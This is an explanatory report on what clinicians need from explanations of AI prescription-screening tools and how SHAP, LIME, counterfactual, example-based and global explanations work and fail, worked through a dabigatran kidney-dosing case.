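Naiseh and colleagues also count distrust as a form of misapplication. Some participants hesitated to use an explanation because they did not know where the data came from or whether anyone had validated it. One participant said, "I am wondering if an experienced pharmacist has looked at this before." It seems harsh to call this an error, since the participant had noticed that the screen gave no reason to believe the explanation and asked for one.

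The study is qualitative, so it shows that experienced clinicians make these mistakes but not how often. It also can't show which kind of explanation leads to which mistake, because the researchers reported only mistakes that occurred with all five kinds.

### What the design sessions produced

The eight remaining participants met online in two groups of four, for about two hours each. They heard what had gone wrong in the first phase, discussed a set of explanations, sketched their own designs alone for 40 minutes and then defended them to the group.

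According to the protocol, participants started from a local explanation that charted 35 factors for a single patient, including 17 about sexually transmitted diseases and three about smoking. Six participants grouped related factors and gave each group one value. One of them wanted a single figure for sexually transmitted diseases, and another said doctors in a clinic would find the full list too complex.

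The clinicians also wanted to see the main reasons first. One participant thought five or six factors should be enough. He sketched a short written summary with the full local and counterfactual explanations underneath for anyone who wanted to compare them. Two others wanted to hide any factor with less than 15% influence from the global explanation. The scale of the global chart they had seen ended at 16%, so their rule would have removed most or all of the factors. A fixed threshold is a poor way to shorten an explanation when many factors each have a small influence.

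For the woman on dabigatran, grouping would combine her age, weight and creatinine into one line, "kidney function: 25 mL/min, limit 30". A busy pharmacist could read that in a second, but it leaves out the most important fact here, that her creatinine was measured during her illness. Ranking the factors would not show this either, because the date of a test is usually not a factor in the model. A short explanation needs to show the values and dates behind each group, or at least make them available with one click.

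#### Questions that start with "what if"

Several participants wanted to test the tool by changing its inputs. One asked whether the tool could leave out the patient's use of hormonal contraceptives and explain again how the prescription might be accepted. Another said it would be useful to try different scenarios. Naiseh and colleagues attribute these requests to participants having no way to check the explanations.

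For the dabigatran order, a pharmacist could replace the creatinine of 130 with 85 and see whether "reject" changed to "confirm". If it did, the tool had rejected the order because of the old blood test. If not, the tool had rejected it for some other reason, or its kidney limit was stricter than the pharmacist assumed. This test would tell the pharmacist more than a ready-made counterfactual explanation, because the pharmacist chooses which value to question.

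Ready-made counterfactuals can also depend on something a doctor cannot change, such as the patient's age in the protocol's example. With everything else unchanged, the woman's clearance would reach 30 mL/min if her creatinine were 109 µmol/L or less, if she weighed 62 kg or more, or if she were 67 or younger. All three are correct, and a doctor could repeat the blood test for creatinine or check that her weight was entered correctly, but her age is useful only if the record has the wrong date of birth.

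#### Dates, gaps and similar patients

Example-based explanations drew the most specific complaints. One participant said that doctors could not use past cases without knowing when each patient had received the prescription. Another wanted to exclude cases from before 2010, because healthcare and the way people live change quickly. Otherwise, the tool could show the pharmacist a dozen women of about 80 who had taken dabigatran before the hospital tightened its kidney limits. A third participant wanted to choose how similar the cases had to be, because similarity is hard to define in medicine.

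One participant also wanted a notice when information was missing from the patient's profile, to know that the explanation was incomplete. Missing laboratory results may have triggered many of the Korean classifier's alerts, and a pharmacist can deal with a notice saying "no recent creatinine" much faster than with an unexplained risk score.

A participant who redesigned the confidence display wanted to know what would make the tool more certain, such as another blood test. For the dabigatran order, the message "a repeat creatinine could change this verdict" would show the pharmacist which page of the record to check. A clinician from the first phase said she would trust the tool more if it sometimes reported that it did not have enough evidence for an explanation.

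#### Signs that somebody has checked

The question about the experienced pharmacist came up again in the design sessions. One participant added a label to the local explanation saying that medical experts had validated it, which she or he thought would help people trust it. Others added links to medical databases and research references.

A label of this kind is a poor answer to the question. It would appear beside both right and wrong verdicts, so it could raise trust in both. Naiseh and colleagues propose a message telling clinicians that several experts have used the explanation to judge the verdict, but they see a similar danger that clinicians might follow the verdict instead of examining it. A link to the source of the 30 mL/min limit is safer, because the pharmacist can open it and see whether the limit comes from the European drug label or a hospital policy.

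#### Participants who wanted different things

The eight participants disagreed about the ideal screen. One based her design on local and example-based explanations and considered the other types complementary. Another chose local and counterfactual explanations. One would look first for the patient's age, smoking and history, while another thought some practitioners might start with infections. They mostly wanted more detail for complex cases than for simple ones.

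Naiseh and colleagues conclude that clinicians should be able to adapt the explanation to their own way of working, but warn that this could bias their judgement. In the first phase, for example, one clinician asked to exclude the patient's age from future explanations. Age is one of the three numbers that determine the clearance of the woman on dabigatran, and a pharmacist who had hidden it would not notice if the record wrongly gave her age as 97. It seems fairly safe to let clinicians reorder an explanation, but not to let them permanently remove parts of it.

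### How far the 2021 findings carry over to prescribing

The design sessions support only limited conclusions because participants read about a doctor whose tool confirmed or rejected prescriptions, but the explanations came from a model that predicted whether a patient had cancer. Its inputs were risk factors for cervical cancer, such as smoking, number of pregnancies, years of contraceptive use and the result of a smear test. Contraceptives were the only medicines included, and the inputs did not cover drug dose or kidney function.

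At least one of the explanations was also impossible. The counterfactual in the protocol states that the model would have predicted cancer for a 27-year-old patient if she had first had sexual intercourse at 29 and used hormonal contraceptives for 13 years. Clinicians who saw this had good reason to want a way to check the tool, so the demand for what-if questions may partly reflect the poor quality of the explanations they were shown.

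The requests about form probably still apply to prescription screening, since a list of 35 factors is too long whatever the factors are, and old cases are a problem in any field. The requests about content, such as putting smoking at the top of the chart, are specific to the dataset. We can infer very little from what the participants did not request. They could not have complained that the tool had used an outdated kidney test or another country's dose limit, because the material contained neither.

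The think-aloud cases were closer to real prescribing, but they were invented too. One of the printed profiles, which came with a wrong verdict, lists the patient's liver function as adequate but his liver impairment as class C, the worst on the scale doctors normally use. A participant who hesitated over that case may have been puzzled by this contradiction rather than by the explanation.

All 24 participants worked in oncology and had answered an email invitation, which may have attracted people interested in AI. Staff in a general pharmacy handle a greater variety of drugs and have less time for each. Designers can use the study to learn which needs to look for, but not to estimate how common those needs are.

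### Four kinds of explanation compared

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, with 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision support systems. They dropped the confidence display and compared the other four kinds of explanation. According to YangLu's *Clinical decision support*, the participants also saw verdicts without any explanation, and some of the verdicts were wrong. Every participant used every kind of explanation, which removes differences between people from the comparison. The participants then rated their trust, and the researchers interviewed them.

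The main results appear in a review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Participants found example-based and counterfactual explanations easier to understand than local and global ones, but did not rate the tool as more technically competent with any one kind. They were also more inclined to accept a verdict that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong verdicts.

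The kinds of explanation that clinicians understand most easily are not necessarily the kinds they need. For example, the tool might show the pharmacist eight women of about 80 with a clearance near 25 mL/min, and report that pharmacists stopped dabigatran for seven of them. This comparison is easy to understand and resembles the way clinicians talk about cases. But if those seven had permanent kidney disease and the current patient was only dehydrated, the comparison could persuade the pharmacist of the wrong conclusion.

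The interviews confirmed that clinicians have little patience for long explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that several interviewees were reluctant to use the tool because some verdicts took so much effort to understand. Others might want a very detailed account, and according to the 2023 study, it would be very difficult to build an interface for every question a user might ask. Naiseh and colleagues found that an explanation's value also depended on whether its design fitted the constraints and scope of the clinician's job.

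Both studies measured or inferred trust, mostly from what participants said. Trust doesn't reliably show what clinicians need to know, because a clinician may report more trust after reading an explanation and still make a worse decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues classify both studies as the work of computer scientists, though medical experts checked the 2021 material. Pharmacists might have started from the queries they send to doctors rather than from a list of explanation methods.

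### Questions about the tool's record

Clinicians outside oncology also ask whether the tool works well, which an explanation of one verdict can't show. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a study based on interviews with medical and AI experts, found that doctors' trust in a system depends on how understandable, technically competent and reliable they believe it is, as well as on the user and the setting. Of these, an explanation directly provides only understandability.

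*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* goes further, concluding that successful use of such a tool depends less on the explanation interface than on how biomedical experts judge its clinical performance and on users' existing attitudes and biases. The study shares some limits with the oncology research. Its patients were simulated, and rushed questionnaires are among the problems it lists. It also points out that real clinicians can examine a patient and notice, for example, a change in the skin.

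Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of explanations and clinicians' trust, including the two on chemotherapy. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect or reached no conclusion, and the two on chemotherapy found that they could do either. The largest of the ten surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more willing to trust and use AI if they thought they could understand its results. The review also found that trust varied with the accuracy of the algorithm, how well it had been validated and what was at stake for the patient. None of the ten studies tried to work out how much trust would have been appropriate. All had a moderate or higher risk of bias.

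These findings suggest that the clinician who asked about an experienced pharmacist wanted the tool's test results more than a better chart. A supplier can provide those results once for the whole tool, so clinicians don't have to read them again for each prescription. The results would include who reviewed the flags, in which hospital and what year, and how many were right. Clinicians may need this information even when they don't ask for it. For example, most of the pharmacists in the Montréal focus groups unknowingly preferred the less accurate of the model's two kinds of prediction.

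### What prescribers and pharmacists each need

There is little direct evidence on how the needs of prescribers and pharmacists differ. Naiseh and colleagues chose cases that would suit both professions equally and report the results for the two groups together. The differences have to be inferred mainly from what each profession does when a tool flags a prescription.

A doctor who sees a flag while writing a prescription can still change it, so the doctor needs to know what to prescribe instead as well as the reason for the flag. For the woman on dabigatran, "clearance 25 mL/min, below the limit of 30" gives the reason, but the doctor must then find another anticoagulant or order a new blood test. The doctor may also know things that are not in the record. If her doctor treated the infection three weeks ago, the doctor would spot the problem from the date of the creatinine result alone.

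The pharmacist usually sees the prescription after the doctor has decided. They must judge whether a problem is serious enough to delay the medicine and contact the doctor, and if it is, they must persuade the doctor. In Strasbourg, pharmacists recorded comments that named the problem and proposed a change. If a flag does neither, the pharmacist has to work out both. The pharmacist would also benefit from knowing whether the doctor had already dismissed the same flag, and why. If the doctor had written "repeat creatinine 85", the pharmacist would not need to call.

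Pharmacists who review many patients also need help deciding which to review first, and those in Montréal found their model useful for this. A doctor seeing one patient has much less use for such a ranking.

#### Interaction flags

The chemotherapy studies don't show what clinicians need to know when a tool flags a drug interaction. The four printed profiles list earlier treatment and test results but no other current medicines. The dabigatran case does show which facts would resolve such a flag.

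Clinicians need a flag to give the recommended action as well as the names of the two drugs. Suppose the woman has recovered and also takes verapamil. The dose her doctor chose, 110 mg of dabigatran twice daily, is then the one the EU label recommends, so a flag that reads "interaction: dabigatran and verapamil" is correct but calls for no change. To dismiss it safely, the pharmacist has to know that she still takes verapamil, that the rule is about the dose, and that her current dose already complies. If the flag named ketoconazole tablets instead of verapamil, the same label would rule out the combination altogether.

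Sometimes the tool cannot flag an interaction because one of the drugs is missing from the patient's record, like the ibuprofen the woman takes for her knees. If the tool listed the medicines it had checked, the pharmacist would have a reason to ask her what else she takes.

### The needs and the evidence for them

The table grades the evidence that clinicians want each item, not whether the item improves their decisions. "Fair" means several participants asked for it or more than one study supports it. "Weak" means the evidence comes from one or two participants. "Inferred" means clinicians in these studies did not ask for it, but it follows from the work of prescribers and pharmacists or from faults in real tools. No item is rated "strong", because the samples are small and the most specific requests came from sessions that did not use prescribing data.

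| The clinician's question | Information that answers it | Evidence for the need |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts led to this verdict? | The few main facts, grouped, with their values and limits one click away | Fair: six of the eight design participants grouped factors, and clinicians in both chemotherapy studies disliked long explanations |
| Would a different value change the verdict? | A way to change an input, such as the creatinine, and run the check again | Fair: requests in the design sessions; counterfactuals were also among the easiest explanations to understand in 2023 |
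| What happened to similar patients? | Past cases with dates and a stated definition of "similar" | Fair: requests in the design sessions, and the 2023 ratings for ease of understanding |
| Has anyone competent tested this tool? | Who tested it, where and when, and how many of its flags were right | Fair: requests in both phases of the 2021 study, and three other publications that link trust to performance or validation |
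| Is anything missing from the record? | A notice of absent results, and a list of the medicines checked | Weak for absent results: one design participant. Inferred for the list of medicines |
| What would make the tool more certain? | The test or fact most likely to change the verdict | Weak: one design participant |
| Where does this limit come from? | A link to the label, policy or study behind it | Weak: some design participants added links to databases and references, though not for dose limits |
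| How old is this blood test? | The date of each result the tool used | Inferred: participants asked for dates on past cases only, but outdated results caused false alerts in the Korean pilot |
| What should I prescribe instead? | A proposed drug, dose or test, with its source | Inferred: pharmacists in Strasbourg proposed a change when they intervened |
| Does this interaction matter for this patient? | Both drugs, whether she takes them now, their doses and the recommended action | Inferred from the EU label for dabigatran |
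| Has the prescriber already considered this? | Any earlier flag, and the prescriber's reason for dismissing it | Inferred from the order in which doctors and pharmacists check |

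## How is each kind of explanation produced, and where does it go wrong?

A rule-based tool can print the steps it took. A trained classifier combines too many small calculations for anyone to usefully read, so developers run a second method on it after it has produced its output. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. It estimates what drove the output and can be wrong even when the output is right.

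### Rule traces

A rule trace lists the rules that a tool applied and the values that went into them. For the woman on dabigatran, a full trace would look like this:

1. Order: dabigatran, 110 mg twice daily. Inferred reason: atrial fibrillation.
2. Values: age 79, weight 52 kg, serum creatinine 130 µmol/L, measured three weeks ago.
3. Calculation: (140 − 79) × 52 × 1.04 ÷ 130 = 25 mL/min.
4. Rule: no dabigatran below 30 mL/min (EU label).
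5. Verdict: reject.

The trace is exact because it consists of the steps the tool carried out. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, likewise say that a simple model is its own best explanation. Some developers still add post-hoc methods to readable models. A scoping review, *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, warns that this can obscure logic that was visible before.

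A trace can still mislead if developers shorten it. Without the second line, the pharmacist would not see the date of the blood test. A trace can also mislead if the tool stops at the first broken rule. If the woman had a second anticoagulant on her list, a pharmacist who resolved the kidney question could approve the order without learning about the duplication. If a rule could not run, perhaps because her weight was missing, the trace does not show this unless developers add a line for it.

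### SHAP and the Shapley formula

For a classifier, a local explanation usually gives each input a share of the score. Lundberg and Lee introduced a widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The inputs are the players and the score is the payoff.

Take a toy classifier that knows only two facts about a patient on dabigatran: whether her renal (kidney) function is poor and whether her age is high. It gives these probabilities of a flag:

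| | Age not high | High age |
|---|---|---|
| Normal renal function | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Poor renal function | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The woman has both factors, so her score is 0.70. A patient with neither would score 0.05. SHAP divides the difference, 0.65, between the two inputs. The share of input i is

share(i) = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

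where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in S. In words, the method adds the input to every possible combination of the others, notes how much the score changes each time, and averages the changes so that every order of adding inputs counts equally. With two inputs there are only two orders, and each has a weight of one half:

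- Renal function: ½ × (0.45 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.50
- Age: ½ × (0.10 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.15

The shares add up to 0.65, as they should. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of splitting the score into a sum has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the score, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model is changed to depend on it more.

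Even correct shares hide how factors interact. High age adds only 0.05 when kidney function is normal but 0.25 when it is poor. The two factors together therefore add 0.20 more than they do separately, and SHAP splits that extra equally between them, which raises age's share from 0.05 to 0.15. A pharmacist who reads "age 0.15" can't tell that age hardly matters in a patient with healthy kidneys.

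The shares also depend on the comparison patient. Suppose the hospital uses the tool on a geriatric ward and compares the woman with other old patients whose kidneys are normal. The starting score is then 0.10 instead of 0.05, renal function gets a share of 0.60, and age gets nothing, although the model, the patient and the verdict are the same. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no such method is free of assumptions and that developers should report the reference along with the shares. They also stress that most of these methods measure association and can't show what would happen if somebody intervened. Renal function's share of 0.50 is a share of the flag score, and doesn't mean that better kidneys would halve the woman's risk of bleeding.

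#### The same patient, explained twice

Real classifiers have more inputs. With 14, roughly the number in the Strasbourg model, the formula requires 8,192 combinations for each input. Shortcuts give exact shares for models made of decision trees, but for many other models the software has to estimate the shares by sampling. It also fills in values for the "absent" inputs from a background sample of other patients.

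Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much this sampling matters. They kept the model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 cases. For a neural network tested on cases from a dataset of 45,000 consumer-credit records, the leading input differed between two runs 43% of the time. The results were more stable on a small diabetes dataset, where the usual leading input ranked first in about 96% of runs. Even there, the top three inputs differed by more than the study's reference level in 30% of comparisons. None of the data concerned prescriptions, so the percentages don't transfer to a screening tool, but the method is the same.

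Hwang and colleagues also found that a confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Replacing the background sample with a few typical cases made repeated runs agree much better. On the credit data, however, the top three inputs from this method often differed from those that SHAP gave with the full background. Getting the same chart twice is therefore weak evidence that the chart is right.

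### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works. The software makes many altered copies of the patient, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble her most. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the classifier's scores. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

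L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, π measures how close each copy is to the patient, L measures how badly g reproduces f near her, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

In the toy classifier, the choice of π can change the result. If LIME gave all four combinations of age and renal function equal weight, it would return 0.50 for renal function and 0.15 for age, as SHAP does. If it gave almost no weight to the patient with neither factor, because she resembles the woman least, it would return 0.60 and 0.25. The woman's score would fall by these amounts if renal function or age, respectively, were removed as a factor, and together they exceed her whole score. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and the chart on the pharmacist's screen would look the same apart from the numbers.

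Sharp limits cause a worse problem. Suppose LIME explains a tool that rejects dabigatran below a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min, and the altered copies have creatinine values between 120 and 140 µmol/L, with only slight changes in age and weight. The tool rejects every copy, and because the verdict never changes, LIME gives creatinine a weight of about zero, although creatinine is the main reason for the rejection.

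*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient, especially near a decision boundary or where data are sparse. Clinicians most need reliable explanations for patients near a boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the simple formula fits the classifier for cases similar to the patient's. This is sensible, but a later experiment with age bands showed that it doesn't catch every problem.

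### Why age, weight and creatinine are hard to separate

Age, weight and creatinine are related. Old people tend to lose weight and muscle, less muscle means less creatinine, and failing kidneys raise it. The usual version of SHAP treats the inputs as independent when it fills in the absent ones, so it may combine the woman's 52 kg with the creatinine of a muscular man of 30. The classifier's training data included few or no such patients, so its score for them is largely arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that score in its average.

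An alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible given what is known about the patient. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent. A drawback of this alternative is that an input can receive a share even if the classifier never uses it. If light patients often have poor kidney function, "weight 52 kg" might appear in the chart merely because it is a clue to kidney function.

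Retraining can also change the explanation. Suppose a hospital gives its classifier both creatinine and a laboratory estimate of kidney function derived from it. The two carry similar information, so the classifier may rely on one this month and on the other after the next update. The woman's score would hardly change, but the main reason shown on the screen would. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes this problem in boosted trees, models that add up many small trees built one after another. Whichever of two similar inputs the early trees happen to use tends to remain the more important one in the explanation, and retraining with a new random seed can swap the two with little effect on accuracy.

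Even the way developers record a number can change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age lost nearly all of its share when the researchers grouped ages into bands. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the effect on 120 people in census data. He trained a model to predict income, froze it, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% kept the same class but had a large change in SHAP's share for age.

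The ranking of the inputs hardly changed in Patel's experiment, so a clinician who read only the top three would have seen little difference. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP between runs, and in four of six tests the bands changed LIME's raw weight for age no more than a rerun did. The fit of LIME's simple formula stayed almost constant even where its weights changed. The blood test results in the Strasbourg model had been grouped in a similar way, so "creatinine" in a chart for that model would refer only to a code such as "above range".

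### Counterfactuals and how software finds them

When the rule is known, a counterfactual takes one line of algebra. The tool stops rejecting dabigatran at a clearance of 30 mL/min, so

30 = (140 − 79) × 52 × 1.04 ÷ creatinine
creatinine = 3,299 ÷ 30 ≈ 110 µmol/L.

The exact figure is slightly under 110, which is why a whole-number result has to be 109 or lower.

A trained classifier offers no equation to solve, so the software searches. It alters the patient's values, runs the classifier on each version, and looks for the smallest alteration that turns "reject" into "confirm". What counts as smallest depends on how the developers compare years with kilograms and micromoles:

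| Single change that reaches 30 mL/min | In the original units | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine from 130 to 109 | 21 | 16% |
| Weight from 52 to 62 | 10 | 19% |
| Age from 79 to 67 | 12 | 15% |

A search for the smallest change in raw numbers would find that the order would pass if the woman weighed 10 kg more. A search for the smallest percentage change would find that it would pass if she were 12 years younger. Both findings are true, but neither helps the pharmacist. The only useful change is a lower creatinine, which neither search would rank first.

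Developers can exclude the useless answers with constraints. They can lock age and sex, and allow changes only to values that a clinician could measure again or correct. They can also require that the altered patient could exist. This would have ruled out the counterfactual in *Explainable recommendation* that gave a 27-year-old an event at the age of 29. Linked values also need to change together. If a tool stores both creatinine and clearance, a search that changes only one produces an impossible set of results.

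The search could change the prescription, which the prescriber controls, as well as the patient's details. Under the US label, 75 mg twice daily would pass at a clearance of 25 mL/min. Under the EU label no dose would pass, so the search would have to suggest another drug. Either suggestion needs checking, because "the tool would confirm this" means only that the tool would not flag a problem.

The figure of 109 is also not a treatment goal, because lowering the number itself achieves nothing. For this woman, the counterfactual is useful because the pharmacist can compare it with her latest blood test, which shows 85.

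### Similar past cases

The usual way to find examples is the nearest-neighbour method. The software treats each patient as a point, with one coordinate for each input, and retrieves the past patients closest to the current one. If the inputs are age, weight and creatinine, the distance between two patients is the square root of the sum of the three squared differences. *Explainable recommendation* used this method for its example-based explanation.

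Here are two invented past patients, both women:

| | Age | Weight | Creatinine | Clearance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current patient | 79 | 52 kg | 130 µmol/L | 25 mL/min | |
| Patient A | 80 | 53 kg | 155 µmol/L | 21 mL/min | Pharmacist stopped dabigatran |
| Patient B | 67 | 62 kg | 130 µmol/L | 36 mL/min | Pharmacist approved dabigatran |

On the raw numbers, patient A is 25 units away and patient B is 16, so the software would show patient B and seem to support the order. If the developers count 10 years, 15 kg and 40 µmol/L as one unit each, which is closer to how much these values vary, patient A is 0.6 units away and patient B is 1.4. The software would then show patient A and support the rejection, and a pharmacist could hardly tell from the screen that the choice of units had decided which colleague's judgement appeared.

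The comparison also uses the old blood test. With the new creatinine of 85, the woman's clearance is 39 mL/min, and patient B becomes the better match for kidney function. Neither comparison accounts for the woman being ill when the laboratory took the older sample, because illness is not one of the coordinates.

Old cases need a date because practice changes, as the clinicians in the chemotherapy study pointed out. They also need a clear outcome, because "Pharmacist approved dabigatran" records only a decision, and patient B may have had a bleed a month later.

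Nearest neighbours also have a problem with faithfulness. The classifier may never have compared the woman with patient A. It may have based its score on her department, while the software chose its examples by age, weight and creatinine. *Explainable recommendation* distinguishes two alternatives, prototypes and influential examples. Prototypes are cases that represent a whole group, though users may read too much into them. Influential examples are the training cases that most affected the prediction, so they come closer to explaining the model's reasons. A clinician might find them puzzling, since the most influential case may not look much like the current patient.

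### Rankings and trees that describe the whole tool

One of the two main forms of global explanation is a feature ranking, which orders the inputs by how much they matter across all prescriptions. Developers can average the size of each input's SHAP shares or use permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the patients and measures how much worse the model performs. The surgical-infection review found that many studies report "feature importance" without making clear what their method was meant to measure.

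Shuffling works poorly with related inputs. If the tool has both creatinine and an estimate of kidney function, it can still use one when the developers shuffle the other. Both may then look unimportant, although the tool would be useless for screening dabigatran prescriptions if it had neither.

Suppose one prescription in 100 is for an anticoagulant, and creatinine decides the verdict on all of those but on few others. Creatinine will then rank low across all drugs, and a pharmacist who consults the ranking might conclude that it can't be the reason for the "reject". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an input that matters overall may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. A ranking for anticoagulants alone would be more useful here.

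The rankings may change when the model is updated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and place every input in order. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the shares over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers who are promoting their own method, so others need to confirm the 68% figure. In their worst case, which applies to interchangeable inputs, the order of two inputs is a coin toss. Creatinine is nearly interchangeable with an estimate derived from it, but not with age.

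The other form is an approximating tree. Developers run the classifier on many past prescriptions and train a small decision tree to reproduce its verdicts. The tree might flag a prescription if the drug is an anticoagulant and creatinine is above the standard range. Clinicians can follow a tree like this easily, but they need to know how often it agrees with the classifier, and on which prescriptions. The imaginary tool flags 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions, so a tree that never flagged anything would agree with it 95% of the time but miss every flag. The figure to ask for is how often the tree agrees with the classifier on flagged prescriptions, preferably for the drug in question.

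### What a confidence of 90% should mean

Most classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1, which is easy to print as a percentage. The 72% confidence in *Explainable recommendation* came from a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees. The number shows how strongly the trees' average output supported the result. It can be read as the chance that the result is right only if the model is well calibrated.

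A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results. If it gives 1,000 rejections a confidence of 90%, experts should later find that about 900 of them were right. If only 700 were right, the tool is overconfident. Developers can correct an overconfident tool by comparing its past scores with the experts' findings, but the correction can go out of date as patients and prescribing change. Training on artificially balanced data, as in Strasbourg, also distorts the scores unless somebody corrects them.

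Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for a particular group:

| Rejections with a confidence of 90% | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest creatinine in the tool came from an acute illness | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All others | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The supplier of this tool could truthfully say that it is calibrated. But for the woman on dabigatran, the same 90% would be no more reliable than a coin toss, because the tool reports the same confidence whether a value is outdated or recent.

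*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends that developers establish robust calibration before they interpret a model with SHAP or LIME. This order makes sense because a chart that correctly divides a score of 0.70 among the inputs is of little help if the true probability is 0.30.

### When two explanations of one verdict disagree

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Explanations counted as disagreeing if their top inputs, the order of those inputs or the direction of their effects differed. In a later survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses were ones in which the data scientist either described an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements,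 such as always trusting a favourite method, or admitted to having none.

Newer medical studies report the same thing. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The highest correlation between any two was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some disagreement is expected because permutation importance describes a whole dataset and LIME describes a single patient. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a 2025 study of British lung-cancer records in which both SHAP and LIME became less consistent as one outcome became rarer. If this also holds for prescriptions, screening tools are likely to be affected, because few prescriptions contain real errors.

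Sarpong and Commey argue that it often makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because they calculate different quantities. The toy classifier supports this, since 0.50 and 0.60 are both correct for renal function. But this doesn't help a pharmacist, who sees one chart with no indication of which quantity it shows. Patel also cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME charts. A supplier's explanation is therefore not independent evidence that its tool is sound.

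The what-if test that clinicians asked for is a useful check on such charts because the tool itself produces the new verdict, without approximation. The test covers only the one change the pharmacist tried, but it can reveal that a chart shows the wrong main reason.

### Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks developers should avoid these problems by building models that people can read. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She also points out that mistakes in the data are hard to notice when nobody can see how a model uses each value, which is the danger with the old creatinine result.

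Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than complex ones. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or a blood test result, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data carefully. Many models usually fit such data about as well as the best one, and she expects at least one of them to be simple.

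The usual objection to replacing a classifier with a readable model is that accuracy may suffer. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues say much the same of deep neural networks. The toy classifier shows how accuracy can be lost. A readable model might add a fixed amount for poor renal function and another for high age. If all four groups count equally, the best such model gives scores of 0, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65 instead of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.70, an error of 0.05 for each group. A third term for patients with both factors would remove the error and keep the model readable. But 14 inputs form 91 pairs, and a model with a term for every pair would be no easier to read than the classifier it replaced.

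Whether a readable model or a black box is better for prescription screening depends on the task. The kidney limit on dabigatran is already a readable rule, so a black box adds nothing. For unusual combinations of drugs, departments and blood tests, a complex model may catch errors that a short list of rules would miss. In their survey *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) ask of every such model whether a simpler one could do as well. Suppliers could find out by testing both on the same prescriptions. If the complex model found 15 of 20 errors and the readable one found 14, a hospital might well accept the extra miss in return for flags that its pharmacists can check. If the readable model found only 8, the hospital should probably keep the complex one and treat its explanations with caution.

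Readable models have limits too. Each of the Korean tool's 1,173 rules is easy to understand, but no pharmacist could keep them all in mind. And a readable rule would still have rejected the woman's prescription because of the old blood test.

### Which question each kind answers

Each of these kinds of explanation suits a different question, but none can include a value the tool never received, such as a newer creatinine result.

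| The clinician's question | Kind of explanation | For the woman on dabigatran | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule did the tool apply, and to which values? | Rule trace | Clearance 25 mL/min, limit 30, creatinine from three weeks ago | Whether the values are current and the trace is complete |
| Which facts raised the score most? | Local (SHAP or LIME) | Renal function 0.50, age 0.15 | The comparison patients, and whether a second run gives the same order |
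| What would change the verdict? | Counterfactual | A creatinine of 109 µmol/L or less | Whether anyone can measure, correct or change the value |
| What did colleagues decide for patients like her? | Example-based | Patient A: pharmacist stopped dabigatran | The dates, the outcomes and the definition of "similar" |
| What does the tool usually go by? | Global (ranking or tree) | Anticoagulant with a high creatinine: flag | Whether it holds for this drug and for flagged prescriptions |
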